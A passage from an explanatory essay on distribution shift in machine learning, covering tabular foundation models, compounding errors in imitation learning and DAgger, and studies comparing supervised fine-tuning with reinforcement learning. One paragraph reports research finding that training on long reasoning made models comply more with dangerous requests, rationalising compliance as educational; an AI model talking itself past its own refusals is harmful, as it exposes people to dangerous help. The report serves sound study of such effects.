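A 2026 test extends the evidence to tabular foundation models, a newer type of model for data in rows and columns, such as medical or credit records. These models first train on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Google's TabFM, for example, learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. A user then gives the trained model some labelled rows along with new ones, and it predicts the new rows' labels without any change to its parameters. This training is a very direct attempt to cover everything in advance, since a computer can generate as many varied tables as the computing budget allows.

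In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three prediction tasks. They measured performance by AUC, as in the sepsis studies.

| Task | What differs between familiar and shifted cases | Familiar test rows | Shifted test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an American votes | Southern states held back | 4,694 | 23,103 |
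| Whether a child has high blood lead | Household poverty level | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | Share of borrowers who repay | 278 | 6,914 |

Loza and colleagues report drops in AUC of 0.003 to 0.060, smallest on voting and largest on blood lead. A drop of 0.06 means that a model ranks the negative case above the positive one in six more of every hundred positive-negative pairs. Models that did better on familiar cases also tended to do better on shifted ones, much as the image classifiers did. They conclude that these models have no built-in resistance to shift.

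Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The loan task has 278 familiar test rows, so a typical AUC there of about 0.72 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, and a moderate drop could be due to chance. All the models share the same test rows, so their agreement adds little evidence. It is also doubtful that "label shift" is the right term for this task. If only the share of repaying borrowers had changed, AUC would have stayed the same apart from chance, because it compares borrowers who repay with borrowers who do not, regardless of how many there are of each. A real drop would mean that the borrowers differed too.

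The paper reports that every model got worse under shift, yet its summary includes some negative drops, which are slight improvements. It also finds no clear difference in robustness between models trained on real tables and models trained on synthetic ones. That comparison is unreliable because it counts TabFM among the models trained on real data. The voting results leave out TabFM and LimiX, another of the nine models, because both needed too much computing power for a table of that size.

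The drop on blood lead shows how a shift can still reduce performance after very broad pre-training. Training on millions of tables may teach a model how columns tend to be related. But the labelled rows in its input came from households at one level of poverty, and they contain little information about how lead exposure differs at another.

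## Errors that build up when a learner acts

A model that acts step by step, such as one that drives a car, partly determines which inputs it receives in deployment, so its mistakes can lead it into situations that are missing from its training data.

The simplest way to train such a model is *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning from recordings of an expert. The input is the current situation, or *state*, and the target is the action the expert took. The trained rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*.

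Suppose a driving policy is trained to imitate recordings of a careful driver. She keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no views from the edge of the road. The policy steers slightly wrong and drifts to the right. Its view is now a little unlike the recordings, which makes another error more likely. By the time two wheels are on the gravel, the policy has no example of what to do. Another thousand hours of her driving would add very few such examples, because she hardly ever leaves the lane.

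### From one slip to a spoiled run

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how much harm this can do. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the chance that the policy and the expert choose different actions at step $t$, in the states that the expert reaches, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over all steps. An ordinary test on held-out recordings measures $e$.

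Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert would. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that the data guarantee nothing, so each of the $T-t+1$ steps from the mistake onwards may cost 1. The expected extra cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a policy makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average if no mistake leads to another. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the average is about 4.9. The bound is 10 because it also covers a policy whose initial mistakes all occur at the first step, which gives it a 10% chance of getting all 100 steps wrong. For a run of 200 steps, the average is 0.2 mistakes if no mistake leads to another and about 19 if the first makes every later step wrong.

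Mistakes do build up this badly on some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time from its own previous output. With the same $e$ and $T$, his formula gives 4.7 mistakes per sequence. But the bound is a worst case, and the number will stay much closer to 0.1 on a task where the learner can easily recover from a mistake.

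### Labelling the learner's own states

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains the policy on examples of the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy performs the task, and the computer records the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with useless states.
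3. The expert says which action would have been right in each of these states.
4. The computer adds the new pairs of states and actions to all the old ones.
5. A new policy learns from the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Every round of training is supervised, but nobody could have collected the dataset beforehand, because the policy's own behaviour determines which states enter it.

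To see why this helps, suppose that a policy has an error rate of $e$ in the states it reaches itself. Imagine a run in which the policy takes the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes, and compare it with one in which the policy takes one step more. The two differ only if the policy and the expert disagree at that one step. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Going from a run that is all expert to one that is all policy takes $T$ such changes, so the total extra cost is at most

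$$u\,T\,e.$$

A driver who takes over a drifting car gets it back in its lane within seconds, so $u$ is small. With $u = 5$ and the earlier numbers, the bound is 0.5 instead of 10. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$. DAgger therefore helps only with mistakes the expert could recover from.

The $e$ in this bound is also harder to keep low, because the policy now has to be right in its own states as well as in the expert's. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy in the series does nearly as well in its own states as the best single policy does on all the collected data. If no policy of the chosen type can handle all those states, more rounds will not help.

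In a test of DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert showed how to steer on a track floating in space. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes learned policies into the expert's, still averaged about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

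In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings had no examples of jumping from right beside one. DAgger's best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting recognition test, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its last guess as a clue to the next letter. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary supervised training and 82% for a program that ignored the previous letter. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same.

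### The cost in expert time

The kart experiment needed about 1,000 labels per round for 20 rounds. At five steering decisions per second, that is a little over an hour of an expert's time. The Mario experiment needed 100,000 labels, or more than five hours at the same rate, but a planning program with access to the game's internal state supplied them. No such program exists for folding laundry, so a person has to do the labelling.

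People also find this kind of labelling difficult. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes a robot oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take control and hand it back. This produces more natural corrections, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time.

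*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes another variant, ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several trained policies disagree about what to do or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. This saves labour, but the robot must recognise trouble in states for which it has little data. The survey adds that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

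All of these methods still require the learner to get into bad states before anyone can label them, which is dangerous on a public road, though harmless in a video game.

### When recordings are enough

The quadratic bound assumes that the error rate per step stays the same as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the bound is too pessimistic under certain conditions, because longer recordings contain more information.

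Errors can also be measured over whole runs instead of single steps. Let $q$ be the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a run. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, $q$ is the same in the expert's states as in the policy's own, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. If the total reward for a run is between 0 and $R$, the policy's expected reward is therefore at most $Rq$ below the expert's, with no extra term for the shift from the expert's distribution to the learner's.

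Training on the logarithmic loss fits whole runs, because the losses at the separate steps add up to a single score for all the expert's actions. With $n$ recorded runs, a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and an accepted failure chance of $\delta$, the expected reward $J$ of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert's by at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

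The length of the task, $T$, affects the shortfall only through $R$. If each step can earn up to 1 point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing, $R$ stays at 1 and the shortfall need not grow with $T$.

This is consistent with the earlier result. At a fixed error rate of 0.001 per step, about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs contain a mistake. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of recorded runs, which gives the same upper limit on the share of runs with a mistake for both lengths. The rate of first mistakes per step therefore has to be lower in the longer task.

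The result needs three conditions. First, the set of candidate policies must include the expert's own, or the remaining error can again grow with the length of the task. Second, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, or quadratic growth can return. Third, the expert must not act at random. Otherwise, the number of recordings may have to grow with the square of the length, and labelling the learner's states does not help in general.

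The experiments met the first condition by giving each clone the same network architecture as its expert. The clones did about as well on long runs as on short ones in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider. In a third task, the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and it failed more often on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the growing complexity of the rule the model has to represent. A human driver is much harder to imitate than another network, because she may react to things that the car's cameras don't record.

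### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument about whole runs counts exact matches between the policy and the expert. That is reasonable for chess moves or words in a text, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner may get within about $1/n$ of such a value after $n$ examples and still never match it exactly. Every run then contains a mistake by the exact-match count, so the analysis has to consider whether small deviations shrink or grow instead.

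An imitator's deviations from the expert can provably grow exponentially, even when disturbances to the system die out on their own and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. In the example constructed for the proof, any imitator whose policy is also smooth and deterministic has an error on its own runs of at least order $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the recordings, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run, until the error reaches a ceiling. This holds for any such policy, however the learner uses the recordings, so it also covers reinforcement learning on recorded data.

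The proof uses two possible worlds that produce the same recordings. Suppose a robot can deviate forwards or sideways. The recordings show how the expert corrects forward deviations, but the expert never deviates sideways, so the data do not determine the strength $a$ of the clone's response to sideways deviations. For one choice of numbers, if the clone copies the recorded corrections, each step multiplies a small sideways deviation by $1.2 + a$ in the first world and by $-0.95 + a$ in the second.

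A deviation dies out only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. These two multipliers are 2.15 apart, so no value of $a$ puts both in that range. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step in either world, which turns one millimetre into 1.4 metres after 100 steps. Neither expert ever deviates, but if they did, the expert in the first world would use $a = -1.2$ and the expert in the second $a = 0.95$, and each would remove the deviation in a single step.

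Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random actions did better than every learned policy. As training went on, the ordinary clone's error fell on held-out recordings but rose on its own runs, so a developer who looked only at the recordings would have thought it was improving.

The worst case need not arise in practice. Foster and colleagues experimented with a simulated walking body that also had continuous controls, and the cloned policy performed well over long runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also assume that the physics of the system is unknown. If it were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable.

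Robot engineers already use several techniques that can avoid the exponential growth. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to a series of actions at a time. If the system is stable without control, deviations fade while the series runs. The usual reason for long series, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions per run leave fewer chances for errors to compound. However, the robot doesn't react to anything it sees during a series.

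Another technique adds noise to some of the expert's runs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that perfect demonstrations may lack examples in the directions where errors grow fastest, and that the noise supplies them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert can correct disturbances. But they show that no method can guarantee this from an arbitrary set of expert recordings when the system is unstable without control.

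The results differ mainly in what the learner knows and in how it can go wrong.

| Source | Main assumptions | Growth of the extra cost with task length |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate per step in the expert's states | Quadratic at worst |
| Ross and colleagues | Expert labels the learner's states and can recover from its mistakes | Linear |
| Foster and colleagues | Exact matches possible, non-random expert among the candidates, shared parameters, fixed number of recordings | Linear at worst |
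| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown physics, smooth and non-random clone | Exponential at worst |

### Cars and robots

Driving is a good practical test because recordings of human drivers are plentiful. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. They compared imitation alone with imitation plus RL with a simple reward, and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easiest scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly, but adding RL reduced failures in the hardest ones by more than 38%.

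One would expect this pattern if cloned policies fail in states that the expert's data do not cover. But RL both let the policy practise in states it had reached itself and gave it a direct signal about safety, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. It also does not show that imitation is unnecessary, since the better policy used imitation too.

Robot developers have since combined human corrections with practice. In a 2025 paper on its model $\pi^*_{0.6}$, the company Physical Intelligence describes a robot policy that first learns from demonstrations. The policy then attempts the tasks while people step in to correct it, and learns from both the corrections and the outcomes of its attempts. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. The company reports that on some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed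 in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

The developer itself reported these results, on selected tasks and using both DAgger-style corrections and RL. They are still evidence against relying on demonstrations alone, because the gains came from data that only the deployed policy could generate. They do not show that supervised learning must be abandoned, since correcting a robot's action still produces a state and a target to train on.

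### Do language models diverge exponentially?

A language model also acts on its own output, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that this dooms word-by-word generation. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, repeat that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length". They give no derivation, but cite a 2024 lecture in which LeCun showed the formula

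$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n,$$

where $e$ is the chance of an error at each word and $n$ is the number of words. With $e = 0.001$, an answer of 1,000 words is free of errors 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 words only about once in 22,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula gives the chance of an answer with no errors, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The expected number of errors, $ne$, grows only linearly. In one respect the formula is too favorable to language models, because it keeps $e$ the same after a mistake, while the argument about cloned policies is that a mistake makes the next one more likely.

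It is too harsh in two other respects, because it treats errors as independent and as equally likely everywhere. Some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of its answers and has an error rate of $e = 0.002$ on the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but half of its 10,000-word answers have no errors.

The formula also assumes that an error is never repaired. Suppose instead that, once an answer has gone wrong, each further word has a 5% chance of putting it right. In the long run, the share of time that the answer spends in a wrong state is

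$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.05} \approx 2\%,$$

however long it gets. The answer still contains mistakes along the way, but a reader who wants the right conclusion has a 98% chance of getting it. This is the usual situation in mathematics or programming, where a false start does no harm if the writer notices it. It matters more in a published text that nobody can take back.

Theory gives the claim partial support. Next-word training is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, so the favourable result of Foster and colleagues applies when the model can represent the source of the text exactly, which no real model can do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) confirms that, without an exact representation, errors are amplified more as texts get longer. A robust version of the training keeps the amplification roughly proportional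 to length. The paper also proves that no next-word objective can do better than linear growth, which is a real limit but far from exponential.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when experts are noisy, learning from fixed recordings depends exponentially on length. Expert feedback on the learner's own attempts reduces this to polynomial growth. Since people who write on the web make mistakes, this may be the best theoretical support for LeCun's position. However, the result counts against learning from fixed recordings, not against writing one word at a time, because a learner that gets expert feedback can still write that way.

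Language models of GPT-4's generation could not be relied on to repair their own errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their own answers without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, because it changed more right answers to wrong than wrong ones to right.

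Models that practised on their own attempts did better. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that RL had raised the score of R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, from about 16% to over 70% on problems from an American mathematics contest. During this training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to revisit earlier steps. If $e$ had stayed fixed and the model had not corrected its mistakes, these longer answers should have been wrong far more often.

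R1-Zero generated its answers one token at a time, so token-by-token generation does not by itself make long answers fail. However, R1-Zero had learned to recover from its mistakes by training on the states they produced, and DAgger also supplies training data of this kind. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to language models that carry out multi-step tasks, with a teacher policy giving the right action in each state the student reaches.

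## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from answers it had written itself, and it learned from rewards instead of worked solutions. Either difference could explain why it improved at long problems. If the cause was the rewards, the weakness lies in supervised learning itself, but if it was the source of the answers, supervised learning might do equally well with better data. To investigate this, several teams have compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same tasks.

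### One problem, two procedures

In one card game, a player must combine four cards to make 24, using each card exactly once. Suppose the cards are a king, a six and two fours, and a king counts as 10 under the instructions.

In SFT, a person or another model writes a solution, such as "10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24". Training then raises the log-probability of each word of that solution, given the problem and the words before it, as pre-training does with ordinary text.

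In RL, nobody writes a solution. The model makes several attempts, say eight, and a program checks whether each one reaches 24. Suppose two of them do, the sum above and $(6-4)\times 10 + 4$. A common method called GRPO gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two right attempts score about 1.7 and the six wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the first two more probable and the others less probable, and then the model tries again.

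The procedures are more alike than they look. With $x$ for a problem, $y$ for an answer and $D$ for the collection of problems, RL maximises the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

and the gradient of this quantity is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

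When rewards are 0 or 1, an RL update pushes the model in the same direction as SFT on the model's own correct answers would. In its simplest form, then, RL is SFT on answers that the model writes itself and replaces after every update.

With RL, the model also learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every score is zero. When a model solves a problem only once in 100 attempts, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight.

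### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation is approaching its limits. In their view, developers have used most of the best human data, and a model that copies people inherits their mistakes and cannot discover what they do not yet know. A model trained on the reasoning of an earlier century would explain physics as people did then, and only experiments could correct it. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects such as exam results or a user's resting heart rate.

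AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then used reinforcement learning, with software that checks proofs, to generate about 100 million more, or about 1,000 for each human proof.

As part of the same argument, Sutton said that supervised learning does not happen in nature, adding, "Squirrels don't go to school." Rothschild again replies that a brain that corrects its own predictions is doing something very similar to supervised learning.

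This reply supports learning from targets, but not learning from a fixed dataset. A squirrel that predicts how far a branch will bend finds out the right answer when it jumps. Recordings of a more skilful squirrel would include few of the bad landings that the first squirrel needs to recover from. Rothschild may therefore be right that targets can serve as the learning signal, and Sutton may be right that the data have to come from the learner's own actions.

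### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the dispute its slogan with the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, on the card game and on a navigation task. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through real streets. It had to name its turns by compass direction during training and as "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" in the test.

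Both tasks had a text version and a version in which the model had to recognise the cards or landmarks in pictures. Chu and colleagues also ran tests that changed the pictures but not the rules. SFT and RL started from the same model, which had already gone through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.

| Task | Training | Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
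| Cards, text | Face cards count as 10 | 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, pictures | Face cards count as 10 | 11, 12 and 13 | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | Compass directions | Left and right | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, pictures | Compass directions | Left and right | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, pictures | Black suits | Red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
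| Navigation, pictures | New York | Other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

(The figures for navigation with new direction words count single steps. The others count whole tasks.)

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score. But in the card game, the RL model still failed 85% of the time under the new values, so "generalises" overstates the result. Its gain also depended on repeated attempts, with feedback from a checker on what was wrong. With one try per problem, RL raised the score under the new values by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten tries.

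RL also failed from some starting points. Without any SFT, the Llama model's output was so rambling that the checker could not find an answer to reward, and none of the RL runs improved. When the model had already had too much SFT, RL could not restore its performance under the new rule.

### An instruction that never varied

RL training provided no more information about the new card values than SFT did, because a king was always worth 10 in both. The rules "a king is worth 10" and "a king is worth whatever the instructions say" give the same result on every training problem, but different results when a king counts as 13. With a king, a six and two fours, the old solution $10+6+4+4$ becomes $13+6+4+4$, which is 27 instead of 24, and a correct answer is $4\times(13-6)-4$.

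*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SFT had taught models the first of these rules, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The training commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test the instructions replaced them with the numbers 1 to 4, and success on this test fell to nearly zero as training went on.

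The researchers then built a fake version of the test in which the instructions specified numbers but the scoring still accepted only the old words. SFT models did almost as well on it as on ordinary Sokoban. They could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the part of the instructions that had never varied during training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as the commands for each training example and explained them in the instructions. Success with unfamiliar commands rose sharply, and success in the fake version collapsed, as it should for a model that follows instructions. Varying the values of the face cards in the training data also worked for the card game.

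Varied instructions did not prepare the models for harder problems, such as larger Sokoban grids or games with five cards. Training on solutions with the reasoning written out helped with these. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the two tasks. The original failure therefore came largely from a shortcut that the data permitted. However, someone had to realise that the command words might change in order to remove it.

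### Staying close to the starting model

RL did not have the same problem, even though its instructions never varied either. One explanation, from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025), is that RL changes the model less. According to Lin and colleagues' summary of the finding, models forget more of their old abilities under SFT than under RL, and this forgetting goes with a larger shift in what they write.

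A small calculation shows why this might happen. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far a new distribution of answers $q$ has moved from the old one $p$:

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives a right answer with probability $c$. The distribution nearest to $p$ that contains only right answers drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Each right answer becomes $1/c$ times as probable, so the distance is $\log_2(1/c)$. In the card example, two of the eight attempts were right, so $c$ is about a quarter and the distance is 2 bits. If SFT instead teaches the model to copy one solution in someone else's style, which the model would have written about once in a trillion attempts, the distance is about 40 bits.

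RL does not have to end at the nearest distribution, but it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. If the model already follows instructions about commands or card values, a small change to the model may leave that ability intact. Chu and colleagues' results fit this well. Before either kind of training, their model completed 80.8% of the text navigation steps correctly using the words "left" and "right". RL improved this ability and SFT destroyed it, which means that much of the difference between the two methods comes from forgetting rather than from learning something new.

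Staying close to the starting model is probably only part of the explanation. Lin and colleagues also tried SFT with a constraint that kept the model near its starting point. This worked better than ordinary SFT on bare answers but not as well as varying the instructions, and it could slightly reduce performance on the training task.

### Longer training on better solutions

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether SFT on one subject can improve a model's reasoning in others, rather than just avoid damaging it. They started with models that had only been pre-trained, which makes it easier to tell new abilities from old ones that survived. The training data were 20,480 maths problems with long solutions that included false starts and checks. Another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and a program removed those with wrong answers.

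After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths but had improved little in other subjects, and it had got worse on some general tests. This matched earlier reports that SFT does not generalise. Ren and colleagues then trained it for eight passes. Its scores on several tests outside maths fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Its answers became much longer as the scores fell and shorter again as they recovered. The researchers suggest that the model first copied the length of the training solutions and only later learned to use their methods.

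The clearest result is on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% although the training data contained only maths. On a test of this size, chance could explain a difference of perhaps 10 points, but it is very unlikely to explain a 19-point rise.

Other training data gave very different results.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | Contest maths (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
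|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| The same answers without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Human solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Long reasoning about a number game | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The third row makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to present its answers properly, because the solutions in that row would have taught that too. The last row is even harder to reconcile with the slogan, because SFT on Countdown, a number game much like the card game of Chu and colleagues, improved a model's science and programming. The model seems to have carried over the habit of trying something, checking it and going back. The human solutions made the model worse, but they were often short and missed steps, so this does not mean that human writing is bad training material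 in general.

The benefit also depended on the model. The smallest one tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse even after long training. Very aggressive training eventually lowered Qwen3-14B's scores on most tests.

Training on the long solutions also made all three models tested more likely to give harmful answers to dangerous requests. The increase was much smaller after training on the same answers without the long reasoning. The models often justified complying, for instance by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on long reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before any training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to look for ways around obstacles, and applied this to its own tendency to refuse. If so, this is also generalisation,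 but a harmful kind.

They also ran RL on the same maths problems, with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They do not claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to the choice of reward. SFT also trained the model on solutions from a larger model, whereas RL trained it only on its own attempts.

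### Giving SFT as many attempts

Comparisons of SFT and RL typically give SFT one solution per problem, while RL learns from several attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected this imbalance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other benchmarks, including science, planning and general knowledge. RL used eight attempts at each problem and raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. The usual SFT dataset held only about 15,000 solutions.

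The team built a larger dataset to match the RL run, with 39,623 correct solutions and 98,641 incorrect ones. The solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B, or a mixture of the two.

| Source of the solutions | Average score with about 15,000 | Average score with about 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 90% Qwen3-14B, 10% RL-trained model | 36.7 | 41.3 |
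| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% Qwen3-14B, 90% RL-trained model | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With the larger dataset, SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions matched RL, and the best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL. That lead is about one standard error, and the team did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so it is too small to show that the mixture is better than RL. With another starting model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

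Wrong solutions helped, perhaps because many of their steps were correct. When Hou and colleagues had another model review a sample, it rated about nine in ten as mostly correct up to the final answer. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones did not improve the average.

The scores also depend partly on whether the model gives an answer that the grading program can read, as well as on its reasoning. The model trained on 15,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give a readable answer. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of this model's gap to RL.

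To find out why more attempts helped, the team had a language model label the method used in each solution, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction. In the RL-trained model's solutions, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times each with one solution per problem, and 132 did with eight. The long tail here consists of rare solution methods rather than rare kinds of input. Models trained on more attempts used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them. Training on a smaller set of solutions, repeated to match the total computation, did not work as well.

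Hou and colleagues add a mathematical model in which SFT fails on methods that are too rare in its data, while RL learns all methods equally. Two assumptions favour RL: the starting model already links each method to its right answer, and RL averages over all possible answers. A real RL run makes only a limited number of attempts, so it can miss a rare method too.

### Where the good solutions came from

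These results weaken the claim that supervised learning itself prevents generalisation, because a model trained on a stored file of solutions can do about as well as one trained by RL. But they do not show that a fixed dataset could have replaced RL, since most of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model already trained by RL on the same problems. Hou and colleagues also used the RL run to decide how many right and wrong solutions to include for each problem.

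Increasing the number of solutions from 15,000 to 138,000 added 5.0 points when they came from the RL-trained model, but only 1.8 when they came from Qwen3-14B. Although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model, its solutions were probably further from what Qwen2.5-7B would have written, which fits the explanation based on distance from the starting model.

The other replies rely on RL as well. Lin and colleagues took their written-out reasoning from a model they had first trained by RL on each task. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1, which owes much of its reasoning ability to RL. In all these cases, SFT passed on what a model had already learned through trial and error.

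Copying can still be worthwhile, because once one model has found good solutions, others can learn from them without repeating the search. The experiments suggest that a dataset of these solutions has to cover many ways of solving a problem and stay fairly close to what the learner would write itself. *On-policy data* are close by definition, because the learner produces them during training. Solutions from a version of the learner already trained with RL only approximate on-policy data, because they stay the same while the learner changes.

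On-policy data do not require rewards. In on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines Lab described in 2025, a student model writes an answer, and at each step a teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities. As in DAgger, the teacher provides supervised targets for text the student wrote. According to Hou and colleagues, the method reduces the forgetting that ordinary SFT causes and uses less data and computation than RL. If that holds up, much of the advantage usually credited to RL comes from its use of on-policy data.

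### The training distribution of RL

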